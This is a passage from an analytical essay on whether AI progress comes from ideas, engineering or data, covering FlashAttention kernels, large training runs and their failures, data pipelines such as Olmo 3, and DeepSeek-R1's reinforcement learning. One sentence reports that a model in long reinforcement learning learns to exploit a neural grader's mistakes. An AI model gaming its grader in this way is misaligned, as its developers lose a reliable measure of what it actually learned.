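| Estimate | Gain per year | Range |
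|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 1.5×–64× (recalculated by Epoch AI) |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | 3× | 2×–40× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6× | 1×–50× |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | 60× | – |
| Mertens and colleagues (2026), converted to a yearly rate | 3.5× | 1.4×–11× across samples |
| Epoch AI (2026), best guess | 10× | 2×–50× |
| Tadepalli (2026) | 2.5× | 1.5×–7.5× |

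These rates measure different things, so averaging them would not help much. The high rates mostly track the cheapest way to match an existing model, which can include distillation from a larger one. No estimate based on training compute fully covers post-training, because companies publish little about how much compute it uses.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that progress at fixed compute has been uneven. It uses about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest scores developers typically reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six benchmarks, limits fitted to earlier models still held for later ones, but the limit in mathematical reasoning kept rising. This is hard to reconcile with steady progress of 10× a year on every kind of task, and is some evidence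 that recent gains came from post-training aimed at particular skills.

### What a better regression would need

No regression on public data can separate ideas from engineering, because no variable in these data sets measures either one. A study that could do it would need records of individual training runs:

- the number of chips, their utilization and the time lost to failures, instead of only the total FLOP
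- which architecture, optimizer and training objective the run used
- which version of the training data it used, and how much tuning came before it
- the runs that failed or that the company abandoned

A study of released models includes only runs whose engineering worked, so it leaves out the value of preventing failures. For example, if bad numerics ruin a large training run, the model never appears in the data.

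Detailed records would still not be enough if everything changed at once, as it usually does between one model and the next. Whitfill suggests using either experiments or an outside event that changes a company's compute but not its methods. One example might be a late delivery of chips that forced a company to train a planned model with less compute. *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's collection of its work on the subject, reports that Ho and Whitfill later jointly argued that experiments are the best way to get better evidence.

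Companies already have much of the necessary data. In 2026 the AI evaluator METR studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff saw internal results for released and unreleased models, along with figures on training compute and staffing. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

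Even with good data, researchers could disagree about which equation to use. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI assistance. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, added the compute used for experiments as a separate input, and the share attributed to AI assistance fell below 50%. A regression on ideas and engineering would face the same difficulty, since each makes the other more valuable. With full records, it could estimate how much a new optimizer or a 10% rise in utilization adds to runs like those in the data, but not how good the models would be without any of the engineering, because no company has trained a frontier model that way.

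## Case reports on kernels and distributed training

Studies of released models have no data on utilization, failures or debugging. Engineers have published these details for some of the kernels and training runs they worked on, often with the speed before and after each change. The best-documented kernel is FlashAttention.

### Why attention was slow

In attention, every token has three vectors of length d, called its query, key and value. For a text of N tokens these form the matrices Q, K and V, and one attention head computes

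S = QKᵀ, P = softmax(S), O = PV

leaving out the division by √d. The softmax turns each row of scores in S into positive weights that add up to 1, and O holds the output. With 8,192 tokens and d = 128, Q has about a million entries, but S and P have 67 million each.

A GPU does this arithmetic quickly, but moving S and P to and from memory takes much longer. Nvidia's A100 chip has 40–80 GB of main memory, which transfers 1.5–2 terabytes per second. It also has memory that transfers about 19 terabytes per second, but only 192 kilobytes of it for each of its 108 processors. The standard code writes S to main memory, reads it back to compute P, writes P, and reads P back to compute O. The processors spend much of that time waiting for data.

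*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoids storing S and P. Its kernel loads small blocks of Q, K and V into the fast memory, works out what those blocks add to the output, and moves on to the next blocks. The softmax makes this method, called tiling, difficult because each weight depends on every score in its row, and the kernel loads only part of the row's data at a time.

The solution is a running softmax. For each row, the kernel keeps the largest score so far (m), the sum of the exponentials so far (ℓ) and the weighted sum of the values so far (o). When a block arrives with scores sⱼ and values vⱼ, it updates all three. In the slightly simpler form that the second version uses, the update is

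m′ = max(m, largest sⱼ)

ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) ℓ + Σ e^(sⱼ − m′)

o′ = e^(m − m′) o + Σ e^(sⱼ − m′) vⱼ

Subtracting the largest score stops the exponentials from overflowing, and the factor e^(m − m′) corrects the old totals whenever a larger score appears. After the last block, o/ℓ equals the output of standard attention, with no approximation.

Training also needs P a second time, to calculate gradients. FlashAttention recomputes it block by block instead of storing it, which takes more arithmetic but less memory traffic. In a test with a medium-sized GPT-2 on an A100, the arithmetic rose from 66.6 to 75.2 billion operations, but traffic to and from main memory fell from 40.3 to 4.4 GB and the time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. By operation count alone, the faster kernel would have looked 13% worse. Dao and colleagues think relying on operation counts had held back earlier work, since many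 approximate versions of attention needed fewer operations but ran no faster.

### From one operation to a whole model

Attention is only part of a model, so the whole model speeds up by less. If attention takes a share s of the running time and becomes k times as fast, the model becomes

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

times as fast. The share grows with the length of the text. Dao (2023), in *FlashAttention-2*, trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters with and without the improved kernel. On texts of about 2,000 tokens, training was 1.4 times as fast with it, and on texts of about 8,000 tokens it was 3.1 times as fast. An outside test in *Is Flash Attention Stable?* (2024) found a speedup of only 14% for a model that turns text into images.

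The larger effect may be on what people can train at all. FlashAttention computes exactly what standard attention does, but the memory it needs grows with N instead of N². Dao and colleagues used the savings to train on longer inputs. In this case the faster kernel gave the model a new ability: it became the first Transformer to do better than chance on Path-X, a test with inputs of 16,000 tokens, scoring 61.4%.

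### Three chips in a row

The first FlashAttention reached only 25–40% of the A100's peak speed. Dao's second version roughly doubled that. It cut down on operations other than matrix multiplication, since these take the A100 up to 16 times as long, and it divided the work better among the chip's processors. But the same code reached only about a third of the peak speed of the H100, a newer Nvidia chip.

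In *FlashAttention-3*, Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024) rewrote the attention kernel for the H100. The chip can do 989 trillion matrix operations per second but only 3.9 trillion exponentials, so the softmax can take half as long as the matrix multiplications. The new kernel therefore computes the softmax for one block while it multiplies matrices for another.

Nvidia's next chip, the B200, more than doubled the speed of matrix multiplication but did not change how fast each processor computes exponentials. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues calculated in *FlashAttention-4* that, for a block of 128 queries and 128 keys, the matrix multiplications and the exponentials each take 1,024 clock cycles, so doing them at the same time is no longer enough. Their kernel computes 10–25% of the exponentials with a polynomial, on a less busy part of the chip. It also skips the correction e^(m −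 m′) unless the largest score has risen a lot.

| Kernel | Chip | Peak speed of chip | Best speed of kernel | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-2 | A100 | 312 | 230 | 73% |
| FlashAttention-2 | H100 | 989 | 335 | 34% |
| FlashAttention-3 | H100 | 989 | 740 | 75% |
| FlashAttention-4 | B200 | 2,250 | 1,613 | 71% |

(Speeds are in trillions of operations per second.)

From the A100 to the B200, the best speed rose 7.0-fold and the chips' peak speed rose 7.2-fold. The gain required new kernels as well as faster chips, which these totals don't show. The old kernel made poor use of the H100, and version 3 didn't run on the B200. According to PyTorch, the project behind the most widely used software for neural networks, the instruction that version 3 relied on no longer existed.

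Gains on a single chip get smaller. The kernel in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) beat FlashAttention-4 on the B200 by 7.3% on average, but was slightly slower in one of four groups of tests.

### Whether FlashAttention is an idea

FlashAttention is hard to classify. It meets the definition of an idea, because anyone can write the method down in half a page and reuse it. Phil Tillet, for example, wrote a version in another programming language and changed the order of the loops, and Dao adopted the change. Dao and colleagues also proved that standard attention needs on the order of Nd + N² transfers to and from main memory, while FlashAttention needs on the order of N²d²/M, where N is the sequence length, d is the head dimension and M is the size of the fast memory. No exact method can improve on FlashAttention's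 order for every size of M.

Dao and colleagues call both tiling and recomputation "well-established", and the running softmax dates from 2018. Their main additions were the decision to count memory traffic instead of arithmetic and a working kernel. The first version of FlashAttention seems best described as an idea about engineering. Versions 2 to 4 contain some clever new steps, but they are engineering because their main purpose is to fit a known method to particular chips.

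### Dividing a model among chips

Faster kernels don't help if the model is too big for the chip. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 GB at two bytes each, and an H100 has 80 GB of memory. Training also has to store gradients and the optimizer's records. Engineers combine several ways of dividing the work:

- Data parallelism gives each group of chips a copy of the model and a different part of the batch. The groups combine their gradients after every step. In newer versions, chips also share out the optimizer's records instead of each keeping a full set.
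- Tensor parallelism splits single matrix multiplications. The chips have to exchange results inside every layer, so engineers usually keep it within one server, where the links are fastest.
- Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips and passes the batch through in small pieces, called micro-batches.
- Expert parallelism, for mixture-of-experts models, puts the experts on different chips and sends each token to the ones it needs.

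Each method leaves chips waiting in its own way. In a pipeline, the last chips have nothing to do at the start of a step and the first have nothing to do at the end. With p stages, m micro-batches and v separate groups of layers on each chip, the ratio of idle time to working time is about

(p − 1) / (vm)

With 16 stages, 4 groups and 32 micro-batches, the ratio is 12%. If the team then doubles the number of chips by doubling the copies of the model, but keeps the batch the same size, each copy gets 16 micro-batches and the ratio rises to 23%. Larger batches would avoid this, but beyond some size they make training less effective.

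*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) showed how to combine data, tensor and pipeline parallelism on thousands of GPUs. A trillion-parameter model ran at 52% of peak speed on 3,072 GPUs. Nvidia's Megatron-LM software then became a common baseline for other teams.

### Failures

Larger clusters also have more frequent failures. Every chip has to finish a step before any can start the next, so one broken chip can stop thousands. If each chip fails once every T hours on average, independently of the others, a cluster of n chips has a failure every T/n hours on average.

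*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days while Meta trained Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 H100s. Of these, 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148, GPU memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches or cables 35. The run still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, so each interruption took away less than 17 minutes on average. Software handled nearly all of them, and only three required significant manual work.

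At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have an unexpected interruption every half hour. Losing 17 minutes each time would waste more than half the run. A team using six times as many chips therefore has to recover much faster or make failures rarer to stay as efficient as before.

The failure rate per chip varies a lot between clusters, so this is only a rough guide. *TrainMover* (2024) cites 7.9 hours between failures for Meta's jobs with 1,024 GPUs, about six times the failure rate per chip of the Llama 3 run. The team training the open model K2 on 480 GPUs had hardware trouble almost every week, according to *LLM360 K2* (2025). The team kept four spare servers ready and restarted the job from the last saved copy of the model.

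Poor reliability can greatly prolong training. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, describes a run that took about 57 days when it should have taken about 25 at its measured utilization. It also reports that training of OPT-175B, an older Meta model, on 992 GPUs stopped more than 40 times in two weeks.

### Llama 3

Utilization in training Llama 3 fell from 43% on 8,192 GPUs to 41% on 16,384 because each copy of the model had a smaller share of the batch. It fell to 38% when Meta trained on texts of 131,072 tokens, which also required splitting each text among 16 GPUs, a method called context parallelism.

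Meta's engineers also changed the model's design to suit the pipeline. The first stage needed extra memory and the last had extra work, so they removed one Transformer layer from each to balance the load. They also compared the loss under different ways of dividing the model and found several numerical errors that affected the stability of training and could not have been found in an experiment on a single chip.

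Some problems came from outside the software. Training was 1–2% slower at midday, when the chips were hotter. When all the GPUs paused or started together, the data center's power use could jump by tens of megawatts.

### MegaScale

*MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) is a rare step-by-step account of where ByteDance's training speed came from. ByteDance trained a model with 175 billion parameters on 12,288 GPUs at 55.2% utilization, compared with 41.2% for Megatron-LM. On 3,072 GPUs, the figures were 59.1% and 48.7%. The speedup over Megatron-LM thus grew from 1.21× to 1.34× with the larger number of GPUs, so some gains from engineering depend on scale, as some gains from ideas do.

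On 256 GPUs, they added their changes one after another:

| Change | Utilization after it |
|---|---|
| Megatron-LM as it was | 47.7% |
| Attention and the layer's other main step run side by side | 52.3% |
| Each token attends only to a window of nearby tokens | 53.3% |
| Communication during computation | 59.5% |
| Faster kernels | 61.2% |
| Data loading and other fixes | 62.3% |
| Batch three times as large, with the LAMB optimizer | 65.3% |

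The first two changes and the last alter the model or the optimizer, so they count as ideas. Together they account for 8.6 of the 17.6 percentage points, almost half. All three came from earlier publications, and ByteDance chose them because they let the hardware work better. Its engineers checked on a 13-billion-parameter model that the changes didn't worsen the loss. The credit for LAMB is uncertain, because a well-tuned Adam did better than LAMB in the earlier large-batch test on BERT.

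In a separate production run of several weeks on more than 10,000 GPUs, training restarted over 100 times. The software found and fixed more than 90% of the faults on its own. Other problems were harder to find. A few machines were about 10% slower than the rest, and removing them raised utilization by about 0.7%. In another case, training gradually slowed even though each chip's computation took no longer than before. The engineers eventually traced this to irregular pauses in the code, such as the ones Python makes to clear unused memory. The pauses hit different chips at different times, and every chip had to wait for the slowest.

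### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 made for export to China, with slower links between GPUs. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the links within a server carry 400 GB per second instead of 900, so the company avoided tensor parallelism during training.

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training a model in which sending tokens to their experts took about as long as the computation itself. Doing one after the other would have nearly doubled the training time, so the engineers used a schedule called DualPipe, which feeds micro-batches into both ends of the pipeline and sends data for one while it computes another. They set aside 20 processors on each chip for communication and wrote some of that code in low-level chip instructions. They also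 limited each token to experts on at most four servers, because the links between servers are slower than the links inside them.

DeepSeek did most of the matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles their speed compared with 16 bits. An 8-bit number covers only a small range, so one unusually large value can make all the others round badly. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups, such as 128 at a time, to limit this error. The H800 also kept only about 14 bits of precision when it added up 8-bit products, which caused errors of up to nearly 2% in a test. The engineers fixed this by moving the partial sums to more precise hardware after every 128 products. In trial runs with two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit numbers.

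The full training took 2.788 million GPU hours, or $5.576 million at $2 per hour. These figures leave out earlier research and test runs, so they don't give the full cost of developing the model.

V3 was cheap to train mainly because its mixture-of-experts design needs about an eleventh as much arithmetic per token as Llama 3. DeepSeek's chips were not unusually productive. C = 6ND, with V3's 37 billion active parameters, implies that each chip did roughly 340 trillion useful operations per second, while Meta's did 380–430 trillion, even without 8-bit arithmetic. Without the work on communication, DeepSeek would have lost up to half of the benefit of the mixture-of-experts design.

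### Reports from 2025 and 2026

Newer reports suggest that mixture-of-experts models are still hard to run efficiently. *MegaScale-MoE* (2025) describes ByteDance's system for training them, which was 1.74–1.79 times as fast as Megatron-LM on a model with 352 billion parameters. But its utilization was only 32.48% and fell to 27.89% as ByteDance added GPUs. The older MegaScale reached 55% with an ordinary model on far more chips.

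Reliability seems to have improved. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance's recovery system kept 9,600 GPUs doing useful training 97% of the time over three months. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. Moonshot used an optimizer that combines Muon with a limit on attention scores, so an idea replaced some of the work engineers would otherwise do to monitor and restart the run.

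### GPT-4.5

OpenAI has published no comparable report on its own large runs, but some of the people who trained GPT-4.5 talked about it in a recorded discussion in April 2025. Amin Tootoonchian, its chief system architect, said that GPT-4's software could not have trained GPT-4.5 without changes. No single cluster had enough computing power, so the team had to train across several. ZenML, a software company that summarized the discussion, adds that OpenAI did several large test runs first and that the system's limits influenced the model's design.

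The team started the run before solving all the problems and kept improving the software during the run. One participant recalled that the expected finish moved from, say, two years away to something tangible. Fixing a few problems made the run much faster and noticeably raised morale.

The best-known problem was a bug in PyTorch's sum function, which performs one of the simplest operations in a training run. OpenAI mostly used its own kernels and fell back on PyTorch's functions only in rare cases, so the bug caused a crash perhaps once in 100 or 1,000 steps. That made the crashes easy to dismiss, even for a very experienced team. According to Weights and Biases, which makes experiment-tracking software, the bug also led to wrong results without any error message and took a lot of work to find.

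Weights and Biases reports that by then OpenAI could have retrained GPT-4 with far fewer people than before. Much of what the engineers had learned was now part of the software. This is some evidence that engineering knowledge accumulates, even though it rarely appears in papers.

GPT-4.5 is also the best-known candidate for a large training run that disappointed. In its paper on the model, OpenAI called it "not a frontier model", a line the company deleted within hours, according to Fortune (2025). GPT-4.5 cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, it scored lower than expected for its estimated compute.

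The bug was probably not the reason. People in the discussion described the loss as predictable and said that for some kinds of data they had begun to run short of text before compute. If so, the engineers delivered the run OpenAI had planned, but more pre-training was worth less than the company had hoped.

### The missing comparison runs

Nobody trained Llama 3 a second time with worse software to measure the effect. ByteDance compared the speed of two systems, but speed is hard to convert into capability. On the example curve from earlier, where b is 0.05, 1.34 times the compute removes only about 1.5% of the removable loss. That small gain may understate how much engineering matters, because a team whose run keeps crashing, or whose model doesn't fit on its chips, may get no model at all. Case reports don't show how often that would have happened with worse software.

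ByteDance's engineers knew their own system far better than the baseline, Megatron-LM, and they may not have tuned both equally well. The comparison also mixes new software with changes to the model.

The published cases are probably not typical either. Jiang and colleagues complain that most technical reports compare models' performance and leave out the systems that trained them. Meta and DeepSeek share their models and describe how they trained them, but companies that keep their models secret have good reasons to keep their training software secret too. Companies also have little reason to publish runs they gave up on. The typical large run may well have had lower utilization and more trouble than the runs in these reports.

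### Whether these gains can compound

Byrnes's argument that such gains can't grow exponentially for long applies to a given chip and training method. Careful work might make a hasty first version 20 times as fast, and many months later another 3× speedup might still be possible. But raising utilization from 40% can yield at most a 2.5× gain, and a 16-bit number format can be halved only four times before one bit is left.

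This fits the evidence that utilization has barely risen. The same commenter on Byrnes's post lists utilization of 30% for Megatron-LM on a single GPU in 2019 and 46% for Google's PaLM on about 6,000 chips in 2022, along with the figures for Llama 3 and MegaScale.

Other commenters reply that new hardware keeps creating new work. For example, FlashAttention's utilization fell from 73% to about a third on one new chip, and engineers then brought it back to 75%. Larger clusters also create new work in handling communication and failures. Byrnes largely accepts this and compares the engineers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay in the same place.

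The remaining disagreement is mostly about how to count engineering work. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilization drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers get it back to 60%. Byrnes would count this as more compute, and he is right that also calling it a 1.5× gain in efficiency would count the same improvement twice. But without the engineers, the company would have had a third less useful compute, and it would lose a similar amount each time it expanded again. Their work therefore contributes a good deal to the trend in compute, even though it adds nothing to the trend in efficiency.

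Comparing against software that had stopped improving would exaggerate the effect of this engineering, because someone else would usually have done part of the work. For example, FlashAttention-4 is at most 1.3 times as fast as the attention code in Nvidia's own library. The value of such work can also disappear quickly. Nvidia doubled the speed of exponentials on the B300, the successor to the B200, so the polynomial trick in FlashAttention-4 may soon be unnecessary.

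## Case reports on training data and reinforcement learning

Faster kernels and more reliable clusters let a company train on more text in the same time, and data engineers choose that text. Most companies say little about this work, but a few open projects publish their whole data pipeline and many of the experiments behind it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes in particular detail the pipeline that the Allen Institute for AI built for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

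### From web pages to training text

The pipeline starts with crawling, which means downloading web pages automatically. Open projects usually begin with Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, and the Olmo team used 104 of its snapshots. The team also ran its own crawler on scientific and educational sites and kept the best 2.8% of the results. In a small test, scores in math and on two groups of multiple-choice questions were each about 2 points higher with this text than with ordinary web text.

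A downloaded web page is HTML code that includes menus and advertisements, so a program called an extractor has to pull out the main text. DataComp-LM, an open project from 2024 whose methods Olmo 3 largely follows, compared two extractors with the ready-made text that Common Crawl supplies. According to *AICC* (2025), both extractors raised scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by at least 2.5 points.

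Better extractors may still help. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) reports that three popular ones look interchangeable on common benchmarks, but that the choice matters a lot for some types of content. Using several at once also yields more text. *Dripper* (2025) uses a small language model as the extractor. Researchers built two sets of about 63 billion tokens from the same snapshots, cleaned them in the same way, and trained billion-parameter models on each. Models trained on the new extractor's text had a higher average score on 13 benchmarks. They also beat the 49.61% scored by models trained on FineWeb, a widely used open data set from 2024.

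Next, simple rules remove spam, adult sites, pages in other languages, and pages that are too short or repetitive. Deduplication then removes copies. For Olmo 3, these steps left only a small part of Common Crawl:

| Step | Documents left (billions) |
|---|---|
| Text extraction | 252.6 |
| Simple filters | 38.8 |
| Removing exact copies | 12.8 |
| Removing near-copies | 9.8 |
| Removing repeated passages | 9.7 |
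| Final selection for training | 3.15 |

Two-thirds of the documents that passed the filters were exact copies of others. Removing repeated passages eliminated few whole documents but cut 14% of the remaining text, including headers and footers that appear on many pages. Earlier studies had found that models learn more per token from data without duplicates, and that after a handful of repeats, repeating a document further soon stops helping.

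Quality filtering comes next. A small classifier scores each page by how closely it resembles good answers and explanations. DataComp-LM kept the pages above a fixed cutoff. Ettinger and colleagues got better results by repeating the best pages when good text was scarce. In one example, they discarded the bottom 40% and used the top 5% seven times.

The best estimate of the combined effect of these steps comes from Patel and Han's experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. Most of their data sets are different selections from Common Crawl, so the 12.0× gain they found from 2019 to 2025 comes largely from extraction, deduplication and filtering. The gain also depends on the benchmarks they used. The Pile, a varied collection that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than the older and far smaller set of pages linked from Reddit. Patel and Han think this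 is because their benchmarks consist mostly of questions about ordinary English prose.

The last step is mixing, which sets the share of each source and topic. The Olmo team trained a "swarm" of models with 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens in different proportions. It then fitted equations that predict a model's performance from its mix and used them to search for the best mix. The rule of thumb was five models per topic or source, or about 120 models for 24 topics. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training these takes about 6.5×10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the compute for pre-training the 32-billion-parameter model. In a test with a one-billion-parameter model, the new mix of web topics improved predictions of the correct answers by 0.056 bits per byte on average, though results got slightly worse on 13 of 54 tasks.

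Much of the remaining work is ordinary debugging. In one test, the Olmo team added conversations in which each speaker's turn was labeled with special markers that the model had not seen in pre-training. The model began printing the markers in its answers. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, was 0 instead of 49.43, mainly because the grading software could no longer read the answers. With ordinary text in place of the markers, the score was 46.02.

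### Rewriting the web

Newer pipelines also use language models to rewrite web pages as clearer explanations, exercises, or questions and answers. The Olmo team had a model rewrite a collection of math pages. Extra training on a mix that included the rewritten pages raised scores by 18.5 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, and by 27.4 on GSM8K. These gains are measured against the model before the extra training, so the rewriting may not account for all of them.

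*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports that adding rewritten text raised average scores by 4.71 to 5.23 points, while random differences between training runs changed them by less than half a point. The wording of the rewriting model's instructions mattered most, and teaching formats worked better than plain paraphrases. Results were best when 60–80% of the tokens were synthetic. Original web text was still needed for common sense and variety of language.

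*RePro* (2025) reports that rewriting only the lower-quality pages still gave 77.2% of the total gain, so rewriting can make use of text that a filter would discard. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports that, in models with 400 million parameters, leaving out text in new formats lowered world-knowledge scores by 4.6%, and leaving out paraphrases lowered a language-understanding score by 4.0%.

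Two studies suggest that distillation, or passing on what a larger model knows, isn't the main reason rewriting training data works. If it were, larger rewriting models should help more. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* found almost no added benefit from rewriting models above a billion parameters, and *BeyondWeb* (2025), from a data-curation company, found little above 3 billion.

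That argument is weaker for text that models write from scratch. *It's All Training* (2026) compares three models with 600 million parameters that differ only in their pre-training data. The model trained entirely on synthetic text scored 16–17 points higher on multiple-choice questions than the one trained on Wikipedia and the one trained on educational PDFs. That is a large gain from changing only the data, but the comparison leaves out the compute used for the models that wrote the text.

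Rewriting is also close to an idea, since anyone can copy a good set of instructions from a paper. Finding good instructions takes many trial runs, though, which is closer to tuning.

### Millidge's argument

Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that forecasters should count data separately instead of calling everything except compute "algorithmic progress". Millidge thinks data accounts for a large part of what people credit to algorithms.

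The main example compares two open models, Llama 2 and the newer Qwen3. According to Millidge, their architecture and training set-up are practically identical, but Qwen3 is vastly better. Its developers trained it on more data, and on data much closer to the tasks people test. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages and could probably answer more questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, a subject that benchmarks don't cover. Millidge also mentions that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-made training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

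Millidge admits having no detailed evidence and proposes an experiment to test the argument. Patel and Han later ran a similar experiment, and its results supported the argument, at least at small scale.

Olmo 3 also shows how much the choice of data matters. Before settling on a final mix, the team gave the same model 100 billion tokens of extra training on different mixes. The model scored 27.5 in math with a mix for general questions and 60.8 with a mix for math, code and reasoning. However, its average on non-scientific multiple-choice questions was 69.6 with the second mix, compared with 78.1 with the first. Neither the architecture nor the amount of compute changed, so the choice of data alone more than doubled the math score. The lower score on other questions fits Millidge's point that much of the progress comes from aiming data at particular tasks.

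Some of these gains may come from leaked test questions. Ettinger and colleagues found entire test or validation sets in popular training data. Removing the leaks lowered scores on several benchmarks, but the GSM8K score rose, apparently because the leaked questions were in a different format from the test.

Epoch AI largely agrees with Millidge and considers synthetic data and distillation the strongest part of the case. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the original's performance with about 3% of its training compute. But some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress, so Epoch AI isn't convinced that these two factors explain its speed.

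Ho and colleagues got their 22,000× figure from how well models predict Wikipedia and old news text. Exercises aimed at math and coding tests would do little to improve those predictions. Data therefore explains recent benchmark gains better than it explains the long-run fall in loss, where the move to Transformers probably mattered more.

### New data sources

An essay from 2025, Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*, takes the argument further. It links each of four breakthroughs to a source of data that nobody had used at scale before:

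- AlexNet, the image classifier that won a 2012 competition: ImageNet, a large set of labeled pictures
- Transformer language models: the text of the web
- learning from human feedback: people's judgments of which text is good
- reasoning models: verifiers, such as calculators and compilers, that can check an answer

The essay argues that the underlying methods are old. The loss used in pre-training goes back to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s, and the basic form of the reinforcement learning used in post-training dates from 1992. If nobody had invented the Transformer, another design might have learned from the web just as well. As evidence, the essay cites researchers who spent about a year adjusting a state-space model, a different kind of network, until it matched a Transformer trained on the same data. It also questions why 95% of researchers work on methods, which may be partly because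 data work has low status.

The essay is right that each advance came with a new kind of data, but this doesn't make the ideas unimportant. The web was already huge before 2017, and compilers existed decades before reasoning models. The state-space model is also a new idea, so its success shows that more than one idea could have worked. An LSTM might also have learned from the web, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate it would have needed hundreds of times as much compute.

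Olmo 3 includes a small direct test of whether data is useful without the right method. Good answers from a stronger model helped only when training contrasted them with worse ones. Ettinger and colleagues had a model that already reasoned fairly well, with an average score of 70.3. When they trained it to imitate answers from the stronger model, Qwen3 32B, its average fell to 64.5. They then paired the same kind of answers with worse ones from a tiny model and trained their model to prefer the better answer in each pair, and the average rose to 72.9.

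### How DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason

Reasoning models are the hardest recent case to classify as engineering or a new idea. They learn to work through a problem at length, mostly through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method in unusual detail.

DeepSeek began with the pre-trained version of DeepSeek-V3. For each problem, the model wrote 16 attempts. A program gave each attempt a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a reward for using the right format. No person or model graded the steps in between. The training algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), then compared each reward with the others in its group:

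Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i. Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if Aᵢ is negative. Ignoring the format reward, if 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct one gets Aᵢ = 1.73 and each wrong one gets Aᵢ = −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every Aᵢ is 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

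The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. If a model solves a problem 15% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 93%. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance falls to 1.6%, and nearly all the work is wasted. V3's pre-training data contained a lot of math and code, and DeepSeek credits this data with making correct attempts common enough. Millidge makes the same point and attributes the breakthrough partly to data.

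DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9% in 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. It reached 86.7% when it answered each problem 16 times and gave the most common answer. Its answers grew much longer during training, and it began to check and revise its own work, though nobody had shown it examples of this.

R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek fixed this in the final model, R1, with several more stages of training on example answers and human preferences. These stages raised a score for following instructions from 46.6 to 83.3 but the AIME score only from 77.9 to 79.8. Most of the gain in mathematical reasoning had come from the simple first stage.

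### What DeepSeek added

DeepSeek researchers had already published the algorithm, GRPO, in 2024 as a simpler version of PPO, which dates from 2017. PPO uses a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the reward, and GRPO replaces those predictions with the group's average reward. This saves memory and compute but may not make the final model much better. In DeepSeek's test on a smaller model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when one of PPO's settings had its usual value of 0.95, but nearly as well when it was set to 1.0. Some of GRPO's apparent advantage therefore came from comparing it with an untuned baseline, a common problem in this field.

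DeepSeek's new contribution was a published demonstration that rewarding correct answers was enough to produce long, careful reasoning. OpenAI had released a reasoning model, o1, in 2024, but it was closed. Most teams first trained a model on worked examples. DeepSeek skipped this step because it suspected that human examples limit what a model can discover.

The rest of the project was largely engineering. DeepSeek assembled about 26,000 math problems, 17,000 coding problems, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic problems. It left out mathematical proofs because they were hard to grade. It also avoided using neural networks to grade reasoning, since a model in a long training run learns to exploit the grader's mistakes. DeepSeek later used a network to reward helpful answers, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

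The engineers also built a system with separate parts for writing attempts, scoring them and updating the model. Running code to check an answer is slow, so the system did this while the chips worked on other attempts. It kept extra copies of the busiest experts and reused the DualPipe schedule from V3. The paper lists 18 core contributors. It credits two with showing that the central idea worked and six with building the training system. Most of the others worked on tasks, rewards, data or tuning.

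### Environments and graders

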